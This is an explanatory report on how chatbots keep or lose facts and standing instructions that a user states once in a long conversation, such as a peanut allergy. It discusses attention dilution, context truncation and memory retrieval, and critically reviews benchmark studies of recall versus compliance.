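# How well language models keep facts a user states once in a long conversation

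## How a chatbot carries a user's fact through a conversation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In long conversations, people tend to mention something once, as they would with another person, and expect the chatbot to act on it fifty messages later. It might be an allergy, a budget, or a rule such as "do not send anything until I approve". Whether the chatbot does so depends partly on the model and partly on the ordinary software around it, and the user sees very little of either.

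In an example conversation about cooking, the chatbot opens with a greeting, which is turn 1 (a turn is one message from the user or the chatbot). At turn 2 the user asks for a quick lunch idea and adds, "by the way, I'm allergic to peanuts". They then discuss knives, a leaking dishwasher and a nephew's birthday. At turn 60 the user writes, "Plan a Thai dinner menu for Saturday", without mentioning the allergy again. A safe menu has no satay sauce or crushed peanuts.

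### What the model receives

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the text it receives and its reply.

The model keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". Chat software therefore resends the earlier conversation with every new message. At turn 60 the model receives turns 1 to 60 as one document, which includes the allergy only because the software has sent it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, notes that the earlier replies in the transcript need not have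 come from Claude. A developer can write them by hand, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only the newest message. The model still has to process the earlier text to use it, and OpenAI bills for those tokens again at each turn. Servers may also keep the model's intermediate calculations about earlier text in a key-value cache to avoid repeating the work. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Recall to Forgetting* that this cache is lost when the interaction ends. If the user starts a new conversation the next day, the model will therefore have no record of the allergy unless other software supplies it.

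The cooking conversation takes up roughly 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words. This estimate assumes that each of the 29 replies between the allergy and the dinner request is 309 tokens long, the length of a sample reply in Anthropic's guide that answers a request to describe language models. The replies then total about 9,000 tokens, and the user's own messages might add another thousand.

The sixty-turn cooking conversation could take up just one percent of the window available to a developer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for the current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model. A person on the free version of ChatGPT has far less space. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a window of 27,000 tokens for the free plan's standard model, shared by the user's text, system instructions, saved memories and the model's internal processing.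 OpenAI put the part left for input at about 12 pages. At 500 words a page, the cooking conversation fills 15 pages, so it could overflow that window.

Even when the allergy is in the context window, it may have little effect on the reply. To produce each new token, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the result. The weights add up to a fixed total, so the few words about peanuts share that total with the words about the dishwasher and everything else in the window. The model computes many sets of weights in parallel, and some may give "allergic" a large weight while others give it almost none.

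### Where the allergy can drop out

At first the allergy stays in the transcript. Once the transcript outgrows the context window, or a lower limit set by the software, some of the text has to be removed or shortened. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop text on a "first in, first out" basis, in which case a remark from turn 2 is among the first to be lost. Other software replaces the older turns with a summary, usually written by a model, in a step called compaction. The allergy is then kept only if the summary includes it. A vague line such as "The user has dietary restrictions" would give the model little help in choosing safe dishes from a Thai menu.

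Software can also discard part of the key-value cache while leaving the visible transcript intact, which makes the loss harder to notice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, studied this for assistants that run on phones and other small devices, where memory is scarce. They wrote 100 conversations of sixty turns each, in which the user mentioned two facts, such as a drug allergy, a medication or an emergency contact, in passing among requests about reminders, weather and shopping. At the end, the user asked for those facts. With the whole cache in place, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly 97% of the time. With the cache cut to a fifth of its size, none of the five methods they tried for choosing what to keep got above 1%.

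Recall collapsed because the cut left room for only 32 of about 161 blocks of text. The opening words and the most recent text automatically filled about 25 of those places, leaving about seven for everything else, but the best method ranked the health fact's blocks between 16th and 59th. Recall recovered only with a larger budget, reaching 43% with two-fifths of the cache and 96.5% with four-fifths. Such methods had looked much better in earlier tests because the software could use the final question when compressing the conversation. A real assistant has to discard text before the user asks the question.

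Somewhat reassuringly, in 99% of the failures the assistant asked the user to supply the missing fact again. But it was responding to a direct question about the fact, and a model has much less reason to ask when the user requests a Thai menu.

Some chatbots also have external memory, which saves facts outside the context window and fetches them when a new message seems related. This can recover an allergy that is no longer in the window, but the software may never save the remark or may fail to fetch it at turn 60. Even if the remark reaches the model, the model still has to connect peanuts with satay and keep peanuts out of every course on the menu.

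### Details, preferences and standing instructions

The peanut allergy is a detail, a plain statement about the user or their situation. "I like my food very hot" is a preference, which should influence later suggestions without ruling many out. "Give me every quantity in grams" is a standing instruction, which applies to all later replies until the user changes it.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, use a restaurant search to distinguish a standing instruction from an ordinary request. The request "Find a Spanish restaurant" is complete once the chatbot finds one. The instruction "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" stays in force, and the user can revise it later by saying "if none are available, switch to French restaurants". They test only turns where a reply could follow the instruction, because a failure at any other turn would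 prove nothing.

Real remarks don't always fit one category. The user at turn 2 stated no rule, but anyone planning a meal would infer one. Among the disclosures that Zhu and colleagues used, the name of a new cardiologist matters mostly when someone asks for it, while a dietitian's order to avoid a food affects every meal. Preferences also change over time. Uddin and colleagues describe a user who grows bored with Christopher Nolan's films, after which a chatbot that retains the old preference gives worse recommendations than one with no memory of it.

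Preferences are also hard to score, because people can disagree about whether a film suggestion fits a user's taste. Suggesting peanut sauce to a user who has mentioned a peanut allergy is clearly a mistake. Researchers have tended to prefer facts with a clear right answer, so the evidence is better for allergies and formatting rules than for taste.

### Asking for the fact, and needing it

A researcher can check in three ways whether the allergy has lasted through the conversation. The simplest is to test recall by asking, "What am I allergic to?" The second is to request the Thai menu and look for peanuts in it, which tests compliance, meaning whether the reply respects the fact without a reminder. The third is to inspect what the software has kept, by searching a summary for the word "peanut" or, as Zhu and colleagues did with the cache, counting how much of the original remark remains.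 The model can't use the allergy if it is missing from everything the model receives, but finding it there doesn't show that it will affect the reply.

A chatbot can recall a fact when asked about it directly, yet fail to use it in a later task. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) placed a remark about a tree-nut allergy in the middle of a long record of conversations, followed it with 38 more sessions, and then questioned xMemory, a system that stores and fetches facts for a model. When asked about allergies, it answered correctly and even recalled that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. When asked for a macaron recipe, it gave one with 110 grams of almond flour. The recipe also had a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so the system had presumably fetched something about the user, but not the allergy.

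Over 125 tasks of this kind, the six memory systems in the study answered the direct question 76% to 100% of the time, but none applied the fact in more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. When Li and colleagues put the fact directly into the context window, the underlying model, GPT-5-mini, applied it in 84% of these requests. They also checked what the memory systems had given the model for the indirect requests and found the decisive fact there at most 12% of the time, so most of the failures occurred because the systems did not retrieve the fact.

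Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar. The 14.4% figure therefore doesn't show how often everyday requests go wrong. The gap between the two kinds of question is still much too large to be due to chance, and it matters because the natural way for users to check what a chatbot remembers is to ask it.

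A model can also fail in this way even when the fact stays in its context window throughout. To detect this, Zhu and Yuan make two copies of the transcript, then ask the model to state the rule in one and give it the next ordinary task in the other. The copies have to be separate because the question acts as a reminder. If the user asks about allergies at turn 58, the word "peanuts" is back near the end of the transcript, so the menu task at turn 60 no longer tests whether the model can use the fact from turn 2 without a reminder.

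Whether a model can restate an instruction is a poor guide to whether it follows it. In one dialogue, GPT-5.4-mini was told to end every reply with its exact word count in brackets. It left out the count when asked about the weather in one copy of the dialogue, but restated the rule correctly in the other. Under the same rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a bracketed count but refused to state the instruction.

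### What a retention figure means

Retention is the share of once-stated facts that the model has kept up to a given point in the conversation, and a retention curve plots that share against the distance from the statement. Zhu and Yuan's curve for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, falls from 92.5% at turn 20 to 87.5% at turn 30 and 82.5% at turn 50. Each figure comes from 40 dialogues, so the drop from turn 20 to turn 50 is a difference of four dialogues.

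The same two researchers also report 91.7% for the same model at turn 50. Both figures can be right because they come from different tests. The test with the lower figure covered several kinds of facts, and a reply had to both obey the standing rule and properly handle the user's current request. The test with the higher figure only required the reply to obey the rule. It used just twelve dialogues, all with numerical, formatting or logical rules, and eleven passed.

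Turn counts need the same care. Zhu and Yuan seem to count a user's message and its reply as one turn, so their turn 50 would come about a hundred messages into the conversation. Their turns are also short: a dialogue with GPT-5.4 had used fewer than 2,000 tokens by turn 12. The sixty-turn conversations of Zhu and colleagues came to 3,000 tokens at most. The cooking conversation would come to perhaps 10,000, and a user who pastes in a few contracts could reach 100,000 in the same number of turns. "Eighty percent at turn 60" could describe any of these conversations. It could also mean that the chatbot names the allergy when asked, that it keeps peanuts off the menu, or only that the word is still in a summary. Readers can't compare the percentage with any other unless they know the number of turns, the tokens in between and the test.

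There are four main explanations for why a fact like the allergy stops affecting the model's answers. The first is that the model's attention to the remark at turn 2 weakens as other text accumulates. The second is that the model can still state the allergy but fails to apply it when it writes the menu. The third is that early guesses and changes of subject during the conversation lead the model away from what the user said. The fourth is that the software around the model has cut the allergy, left it out of a summary or failed to retrieve it, so it is no longer in the text the model receives at turn 60.

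## The view that attention to the fact thins out as text accumulates

On this view, the model still processes the allergy in the transcript at turn 60, but the allergy affects the reply less than it did at turn 3. This is usually called attention dilution, because any given passage gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, compares it to a long talk among friends that opens with a remark about Wednesday's weather. Once the friends have moved on to work and a film, someone who heard only the last ten minutes couldn't guess the day, although "the opening line is still in the room".

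A looser version of the same idea appears in writing for developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes a growing context as straining a limited "attention budget". *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) lists dilution as one of several problems in long conversations, along with interference from the model's own earlier errors.

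### Why more text leaves less weight for each word

Each set of attention weights comes from a part of the model called a head. To produce the next token, a head compares a list of numbers computed at the current position (the query) with a list computed for each earlier token (the key). The comparison gives each token a score, s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

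weight of token j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Every new token adds to the bottom of the fraction, so an earlier token's weight falls unless its score rises.

Suppose the remark about peanuts takes up 20 tokens. If all tokens score equally, the remark gets 2% of the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.02% in a context of 100,000. To get half the weight, its tokens must score higher than the others by a margin d, where 20 × exp(d) equals the number of other tokens. That margin is about 3.9 at 1,000 tokens and 8.5 at 100,000.

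| Tokens in the context | Remark's share if all scores are equal | Margin needed for half the weight | Remark's share if its margin stays at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.2 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 8.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 10.8 | 0.1% |

The last column gives the simplest case for dilution. A margin that was ample early in the conversation becomes far too small later, even though the remark has not changed. But the required margin, shown in the third column, rises by only 2.3 points with each tenfold increase in text, and a trained model may well produce margins of that size.

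The table also treats all the other text as equally irrelevant, but real text always varies in relevance. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the thinning depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top. A thousand tokens about a dishwasher may barely reduce the attention weight on the peanut remark, while one sentence about a nephew's egg allergy could cut it by nearly half.

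### Instruction drift in 2024

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect attention with forgotten instructions. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, a text that a developer places at the start of a conversation, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced one copy's message with a test question for the other, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

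Across 200 conversations, the tested copy drifted from its instruction within eight rounds (sixteen turns). It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's replies. GPT-3.5, a commercial model of the time, drifted less, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked attention to the system prompt in a smaller model from the same family, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. In the attention head they plotted, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If added text simply diluted attention, the share would fall smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They explain the drops by arguing that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the other speaker's words bring in outside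 material. They proved this only for a simplified model with several standard parts removed. If they are right, sixty turns of varied questions would do more harm than one very long reply of the same total length.

The researchers said they had observed "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. To go further, they artificially raised attention to the system prompt with a method they call split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of a head's attention is p, the method replaces it with p raised to a power k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other shares so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

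Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. For the same drop in score, it kept the model at least as stable as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later, which is a weakness in a method meant to fix a problem that grows with length. The comparison used only five system prompts. Even so, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still proposes attention decay as a contributing cause of models slipping out of an assigned role.

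### How quickly a prompt fades

Xiang tried to measure the loss of influence inside the model without relying on attention weights. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The next layer computes its own hidden state from these numbers, and the model uses the last layer's to predict the next word. The experiment takes two prompts that differ, perhaps by one word, and adds the same text after both. Any remaining difference between the two hidden states must then come from the prompts, and Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

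Xiang used Wikipedia passages as the shared text. If the model had written its own continuations, the two prompts would have led to different text, and a difference in hidden states could have been a reaction to that text. There were 400 pairs of prompts, a hundred each of sentences with one word changed, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. The models were small: three sizes of Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints from different stages of training, and two of Qwen2.5.

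The offset shrank roughly as a power law, in proportion to t^−α after t tokens of shared text. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers, so ten times as much text leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the offset. If attention were spread evenly and nothing else carried the prompt forward, α would be 1 and a tenth would remain.

The size of the difference between the prompts had little effect on how quickly it faded. In the last layer measured in the smallest Pythia model, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded with an exponent of 0.70 and that from a one-word change with 0.69, although the unrelated sentences started further apart. This is somewhat worrying for a fact such as an allergy, because it suggests that a larger difference does not fade more slowly. However, none of these prompts contained a fact needed later in the text.

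A later token can draw on the prompt by attending to it directly, or by attending to intermediate tokens that have already absorbed something from it, which Xiang calls relay. In the first layer, where relay is impossible, the prompt's offsets in trained Pythia models faded with exponents close to 1, as dilution predicts. In untrained networks with random weights, relay was strong and the offsets faded more slowly, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. Early training weakened relay. So a trained model loses the trace of its prompt faster than an untrained one, perhaps because it has learned to attend to recent and relevant text.

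#### The theorem and its limits

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset for a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the offset after t tokens is at most

C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C is a constant that depends on the model. The logarithmic term grows much more slowly than t, so the limit eventually goes to zero. Given the same intervening text, two different prompts would in the end lead to the same prediction for the next word.

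The theorem's limit is informative only when t is much larger than P × exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a query assigns. In the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the typical gap in layers 1 to 3 was 17 or 18, and exp(17) is about 24 million. For a prompt of 28 tokens, the theorem would start to apply only after several hundred million tokens, but the measurements stopped at around two thousand. Xiang says that the theorem does not predict the exponents of trained models, which have to be treated as measurements. It is also unsafe to extrapolate them to 100,000 tokens, because in the Qwen models the fading had already slowed by the end of the measured range.

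#### Putting the attention back

If dilution causes the fading, cancelling the dilution should stop it. Xiang added a bonus to the score of each prompt token equal to the logarithm of the text length divided by the prompt length. For a 20-token prompt, the bonus is 3.9 at 1,000 tokens and 8.5 at 100,000, the same as the margins in the table above. If attention were otherwise even, the bonus would keep the prompt's share at about half, however long the text became.

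In the trained 160-million-parameter model, the bonus cut the last-layer exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long passage just after the prompt, and the exponent fell only to 0.53. The bonus on the prompt also made the model worse at predicting the Wikipedia text, raising perplexity by 16%, compared with 10% for the control. At half strength, the bonus cut the exponent to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6%. A version tuned separately for each head stopped the fading altogether but badly impaired the model, raising perplexity by at least 140%.

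Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting measured in these networks. The control shows that attention to the prompt in particular preserves the offset. It is weaker evidence that dilution caused the forgetting, because a bonus that keeps growing with length could also mask a decline with another cause.

Xiang then tested the bonus on behavior a user would notice. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, had an instruction in its system prompt to answer in French, while a user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story. Xiang ran 32 conversations of eight exchanges each for every setting. Without a bonus, 78% of the conversations (25 of 32) stayed in French throughout. That rose to 84% or 91% with a growing bonus, depending on its strength, and to 84% or 88% with a constant bonus of the same average size. Even the best result was only four more conversations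 than without a bonus, and Xiang rightly calls the difference a trend.

The constant bonus did about as well as the growing one. If the problem were a steadily shrinking share of attention, a bonus that grows with the text should do better late in the conversation, though eight exchanges may be too few to show this. So far, the result supports only the weaker claim that extra attention to an instruction helps a model follow it.

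The side effects were mild in these conversations. Replies became about 10% shorter, and the first reply was more likely to discuss the instruction. The side effects were worse when Xiang forced the model to write one very long answer. The share of answers whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of that discussion was filler written after the story had ended. A chatbot treated this way might keep peanuts off the menu but also mention the allergy when giving advice about the dishwasher.

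Some information lasts because the later text keeps repeating it. When Xiang let the models write freely, a simple classifier applied to the text after 512 tokens could no longer detect a changed detail in the prompt, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each French sentence makes the next one likely to be French. An instruction to give quantities in grams may be reinforced in the same way, since every recipe that follows it adds an example to the transcript, but an allergy that hasn't come up since turn 2 is not.

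### Finding one document among ten thousand

Xiang's texts were short, but Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, looked for dilution at up to a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a question and a collection of short documents, then give the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. They gave the model 256 documents at a time in training and between 500 and 10,000 in testing, when many were chosen because they resembled the right one.

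On web search questions, the model named the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents and 0.2% of the time among 10,000. To find out why, the researchers examined layer 19, where the first digit of the model's answer begins to form. They split attention's contribution at that layer into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. With more documents, the right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total size of the contribution fell by only about a third. The layer was still passing on information, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

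Some attention heads still picked out the right document when the model didn't. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer scored the right document highest for 33% of questions, while the model answered 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the first figure fell to 8%.

The researchers then measured how much of the loss was due to length alone. In the heads that did the searching, the right document's odds of receiving attention fell by a factor of about 2,800. The twentyfold increase in documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of about 140 came from the right document's score falling relative to the others. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, also separates the effect of the number of tokens from that of the contrast between their scores. Only the first effect is dilution in the sense of the table above. Much of the loss of contrast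 may come from the model having to handle about forty times as many documents as it saw in training.

#### What the repairs recover

One repair is length-aware softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025 under the name Scalable-Softmax. It multiplies every score by s × log N, where N is the number of items and s is a learned constant, so that gaps between scores widen as the collection grows. If the right document outscores each of the others by a gap g, its weight becomes roughly

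1 / (1 + N^(1 − s × g))

If s × g is greater than 1, this weight doesn't shrink as N grows. With s = 0.43, the starting value in the experiment, and g = 3, the right document among 10,000 would get about 93% of the weight, compared with 0.2% under ordinary softmax.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) shows that too little sharpening leaves the leading candidates mixed together, while too much puts nearly all the weight on a single token. Hayase and Karakida note that published rules differ on how fast the multiplier should grow, and attribute this to different assumptions about close competitors.

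The second repair, sparse attention, reduces the number of competing documents. At layer 16 the model ranks the documents by its attention scores, and the later layers use only the top 256. Gollapudi and colleagues compared both repairs with a conventional search system built on the same small model, and also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, without special training. The conventional system converts each document and question separately into a list of numbers, then finds the document whose list is closest to the question's. The table gives the percentage of web search questions for which each system ranked the right document first.

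| Documents | Original model | Length-aware softmax | Sparse attention | Conventional search | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

Both repairs change the competition for attention, and both recover most of the performance the original model lost relative to conventional search. This is good evidence that dilution, in the broad sense that includes lost contrast, caused the collapse. Length-aware softmax did not fully restore attention to the right document, which typically received about 2% of the attention in the searching heads at 10,000 documents because the other documents' scores had risen too.

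The conventional search system in the table compares each document with the question separately, so the documents don't compete for a fixed total of attention. Its score still falls from 95.5% to 20.2%, and most of that fall must come from the growing number of documents that look like the answer. Gemini-3-flash's score declines in nearly the same way. The researchers present this as a sign that the problem goes beyond their own small model, but they couldn't inspect Gemini's attention, and a harder search would explain the decline equally well.

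Another test, closer to a user's stated preferences, used short biographies listing what people like, with questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" Among 10,000 biographies, the original model was right 0.1% of the time, conventional search 2.9%, and the model with both repairs 13.5%. The cooking conversation is a much easier case because it has one user and perhaps two or three remarks about allergies, while these tests had thousands of near matches.

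### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection to the early evidence is that attention weights are a poor guide to what influences a model. Many heads put large weights on tokens that carry little information, called attention sinks, such as the first token in the context. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the fading of the offset only during a brief stage of training. Before that stage, measuring attention to the prompt missed relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights.

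*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer mismatch between attention and effect. The experiment inserted messages with five different wordings into a model's context and measured how much attention each received and whether it affected the model's tendency to abandon its task. A scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect, while the only wording that changed the model's behaviour ranked third in attention. This shows that a passage can receive plenty of attention without influencing the model, though the comparison rested on 36 matched cases in a setting far from ordinary chat.

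Defenders of the attention account can accept most of this. *HIPO* (2026), a method for training models to respect system prompts, treats attention weights as a "mechanistic signature" that falls short of causal proof. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) likewise uses attention patterns only as description, and tests causes by blocking the model's access to a passage. The relevant evidence therefore comes from experiments that changed attention and observed the result. Split-softmax, Xiang's bonus and the two retrieval repairs all did this, and in each case more attention to the right passage improved the outcome.

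However, they pass it on small or old models. Xiang's largest had 1.5 billion parameters and the document-finding model had 0.6 billion. LLaMA2-chat-70B is bigger but dates from 2023. In Xiang's defense, the exponents hardly changed between Pythia models of 160 million and one billion parameters, and Gollapudi and colleagues found the same pattern in a second small model from another family. But neither comparison includes a model anywhere near the size of a current commercial chatbot, and outsiders can't alter the attention of a model they can only use through a company's servers.

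Newer models may also already partly correct the problem. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Scout rescales its attention scores at run time to help with very long contexts. Xiang's theorem does not cover scalings that keep growing with length, and Xiang expects models that use them to retain a prompt for longer. Training for conversation could also matter. Li and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised LLaMA2-7B's attention to its system prompt, although attention still declined over a conversation. Xiang measured the exponents only in models without such training.

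A model may still be able to use a fact after its background influence has faded. Xiang's Wikipedia passages contained nothing to direct the model's attention back to the prompt. When a user asks "What am I allergic to?", the question produces a new query, which may give the peanut remark a very high score even after thousands of tokens in which the remark received almost no attention. The margin of 8.5 needed at 100,000 tokens may be achievable, since the gap between the highest and lowest scores was already 17 or 18 in the early layers of a tiny Pythia model. In the phone-assistant study by Zhu and colleagues, a small model with its full cache nearly always answered such questions correctly.

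The reply is that a request for a Thai menu shares no words with "I'm allergic to peanuts", so the remark's margin over the surrounding text is probably smaller, and extra text overwhelms smaller margins first. None of these experiments tested this directly, since Xiang's French test measured only compliance and the document search measured only whether a model could find what a question asked for. If the reply is right, a chatbot could still answer a direct question about the allergy long after it had started suggesting dishes that contain peanuts.

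## The view that the fact is remembered but not applied

On this view, a chatbot that includes peanuts in a menu at turn 60 can usually still name the user's peanut allergy if asked. If most failures happen this way, larger context windows and better search won't fix them on their own, because both only help the model retrieve a fact it can already state.

*TellOnce* (2026), a paper on AI coding assistants, calls this mismatch the access–compliance gap. The finished code can violate a user's correction even when software has saved the correction, fetched it and shown it to the assistant. From 32 transcripts of about a million tokens each, the researchers collected 142 cases in which an assistant's behavior conflicted with a user's correction. Because the collection includes only conflicts, it can't show how often assistants follow corrections. The transcripts also don't show whether the assistant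 could have stated the correction at the time.

### Testing recall and compliance at the same point

Zhu and Yuan's test, StateTrack-Bench, checks both. Each conversation contains one of five kinds of rule or fact that has to last. A numerical rule might set a word count, and a format rule might require exactly three bullet points. A persona rule assigns a manner of speaking, such as writing like a Victorian letter-writer who never uses contractions. A logical rule sets a condition, such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50. The fifth kind, which is closest to the peanut allergy, is a fact or preference that the model needs later.

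The distractor turns stay on the same general subject but share almost no words with the rule. Some make the rule harder to keep. For example, after asking for exactly three bullet points, the user might ask for the pros and cons of several approaches, which invites a longer answer.

At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the model received a request to which the rule applied. It passed only if its reply obeyed the rule and handled the request properly. Whenever a model failed, the researchers made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to list its active instructions. Each of the seven models took 125 tests.

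| Model | Retention (rule obeyed and request answered) | Failures | Failures in which the model could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule it had apparently broken. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but the share is still 84.4% without it. With only 32 failures left, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

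In these short conversations, retention averaged 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so gradual loss over many turns can't explain most of the failures.

Scores fell as conversations grew longer. Zhu and Yuan tested three models on the same 40 dialogues. GPT-5.4's score fell to 82.5% at turn 50. Between turns 20 and 50, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 47.5% to 32.5%. Zhu and Yuan report that in 91.3% of the failures at turns 30 to 50, the model recalled the fact but violated it, though most of the failures were again Gemini's.

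They also tested the other six models on twelve dialogues with numerical, format or logical rules. The models obeyed the rule 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. In all seven violations among the 72 tests at turn 50, the model could state the rule. However, five of the seven involved counting something in the model's own reply. A model can remember such a rule, try to follow it and miscount, as easily in its first reply as in its fiftieth, whereas leaving peanuts out of a menu requires no counting.

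### How far to trust the 88.6%

The paper's figures for the five kinds of rule are inconsistent. Zhu and Yuan report 98.4% overall for GPT-5.4-mini but no more than 96% for any one kind, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. They also report that GPT-5.4 scored 90.4% on format rules, which no number of passes out of 25 tests can produce.

In the paper's category table, models passed 95.4% of tests with facts, but only 87.7% with numerical rules, 85.5% with format rules and 83.5% with logical rules. The text of the paper gives a second set of averages, which, unlike the table's, match the 79 failures. The gaps there are smaller, with 93.7% for facts, 91.4% for numerical and format rules, and 88.6% for logical rules. That means the models failed 11 of 175 tests with facts and 20 of 175 with logical rules. Facts probably do hold up better than formal rules, but the advantage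 may be slight.

GPT-5.4 judged all the replies, including its own, although the paper states that no model judged itself. This self-judging probably made little difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro re-scored 200 replies, their scores matched GPT-5.4's on 94% and 91.5% of them. In a separate check of 120 replies, the majority verdict of three human raters matched GPT-5.4's 93.3% of the time.

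The definition of failure is a bigger problem. A reply that obeys the rule but answers the request badly counts as a failure, so the model can be recorded as having remembered the rule and broken it even though it obeyed. Zhu and Yuan scored obedience to the rule and handling of the request separately for another 70 replies. Of the 30 that failed, 17 had obeyed the rule and only mishandled the request. If the main test includes many such cases, 88.6% is too high.

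The same 70 replies also raise doubts about the recall test. Thirteen of them broke the rule, and the model could state the rule in only three of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not state it in any of ten attempts, though it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated it once in ten attempts, partly because it sometimes refused. The paper's appendix shows the rule in a system prompt, and a model may avoid repeating text that a developer placed there. Because a model's recall score can range from nearly perfect to zero depending on the details of the test, the study is stronger evidence that this kind of failure exists than that it accounts for nearly nine-tenths of failures.

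The system prompt also told the models that the rule applied to every reply. A user who mentions an allergy while asking about lunch gives the model a much weaker signal.

### Preferences that models ignore until reminded

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a test that comes closer to the case of a passing remark. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, and each preference appears in three forms, for 3,000 pairs in total. The user may state the preference outright, reveal it by choosing among options the chatbot offers, or mention it briefly during a conversation about something else.

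The researchers chose requests for which an ordinary, helpful answer would probably go against the preference. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers separated the preference from the request with unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. They counted a user's message and the reply as one turn.

The table gives the percentage of replies that followed a preference stated outright, averaged over 20 topics. The reminder was a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without repeating the preference.

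| Length of conversation | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet with reminder | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns (200 tokens) | 80 | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| 5 turns (1,000 tokens) | 18 | 99 | 19 | 92 |
| 10 turns (3,000 tokens) | 13 | 99 | 16 | 92 |
| 50 turns (16,000 tokens) | 8 | 87 | 9 | 53 |
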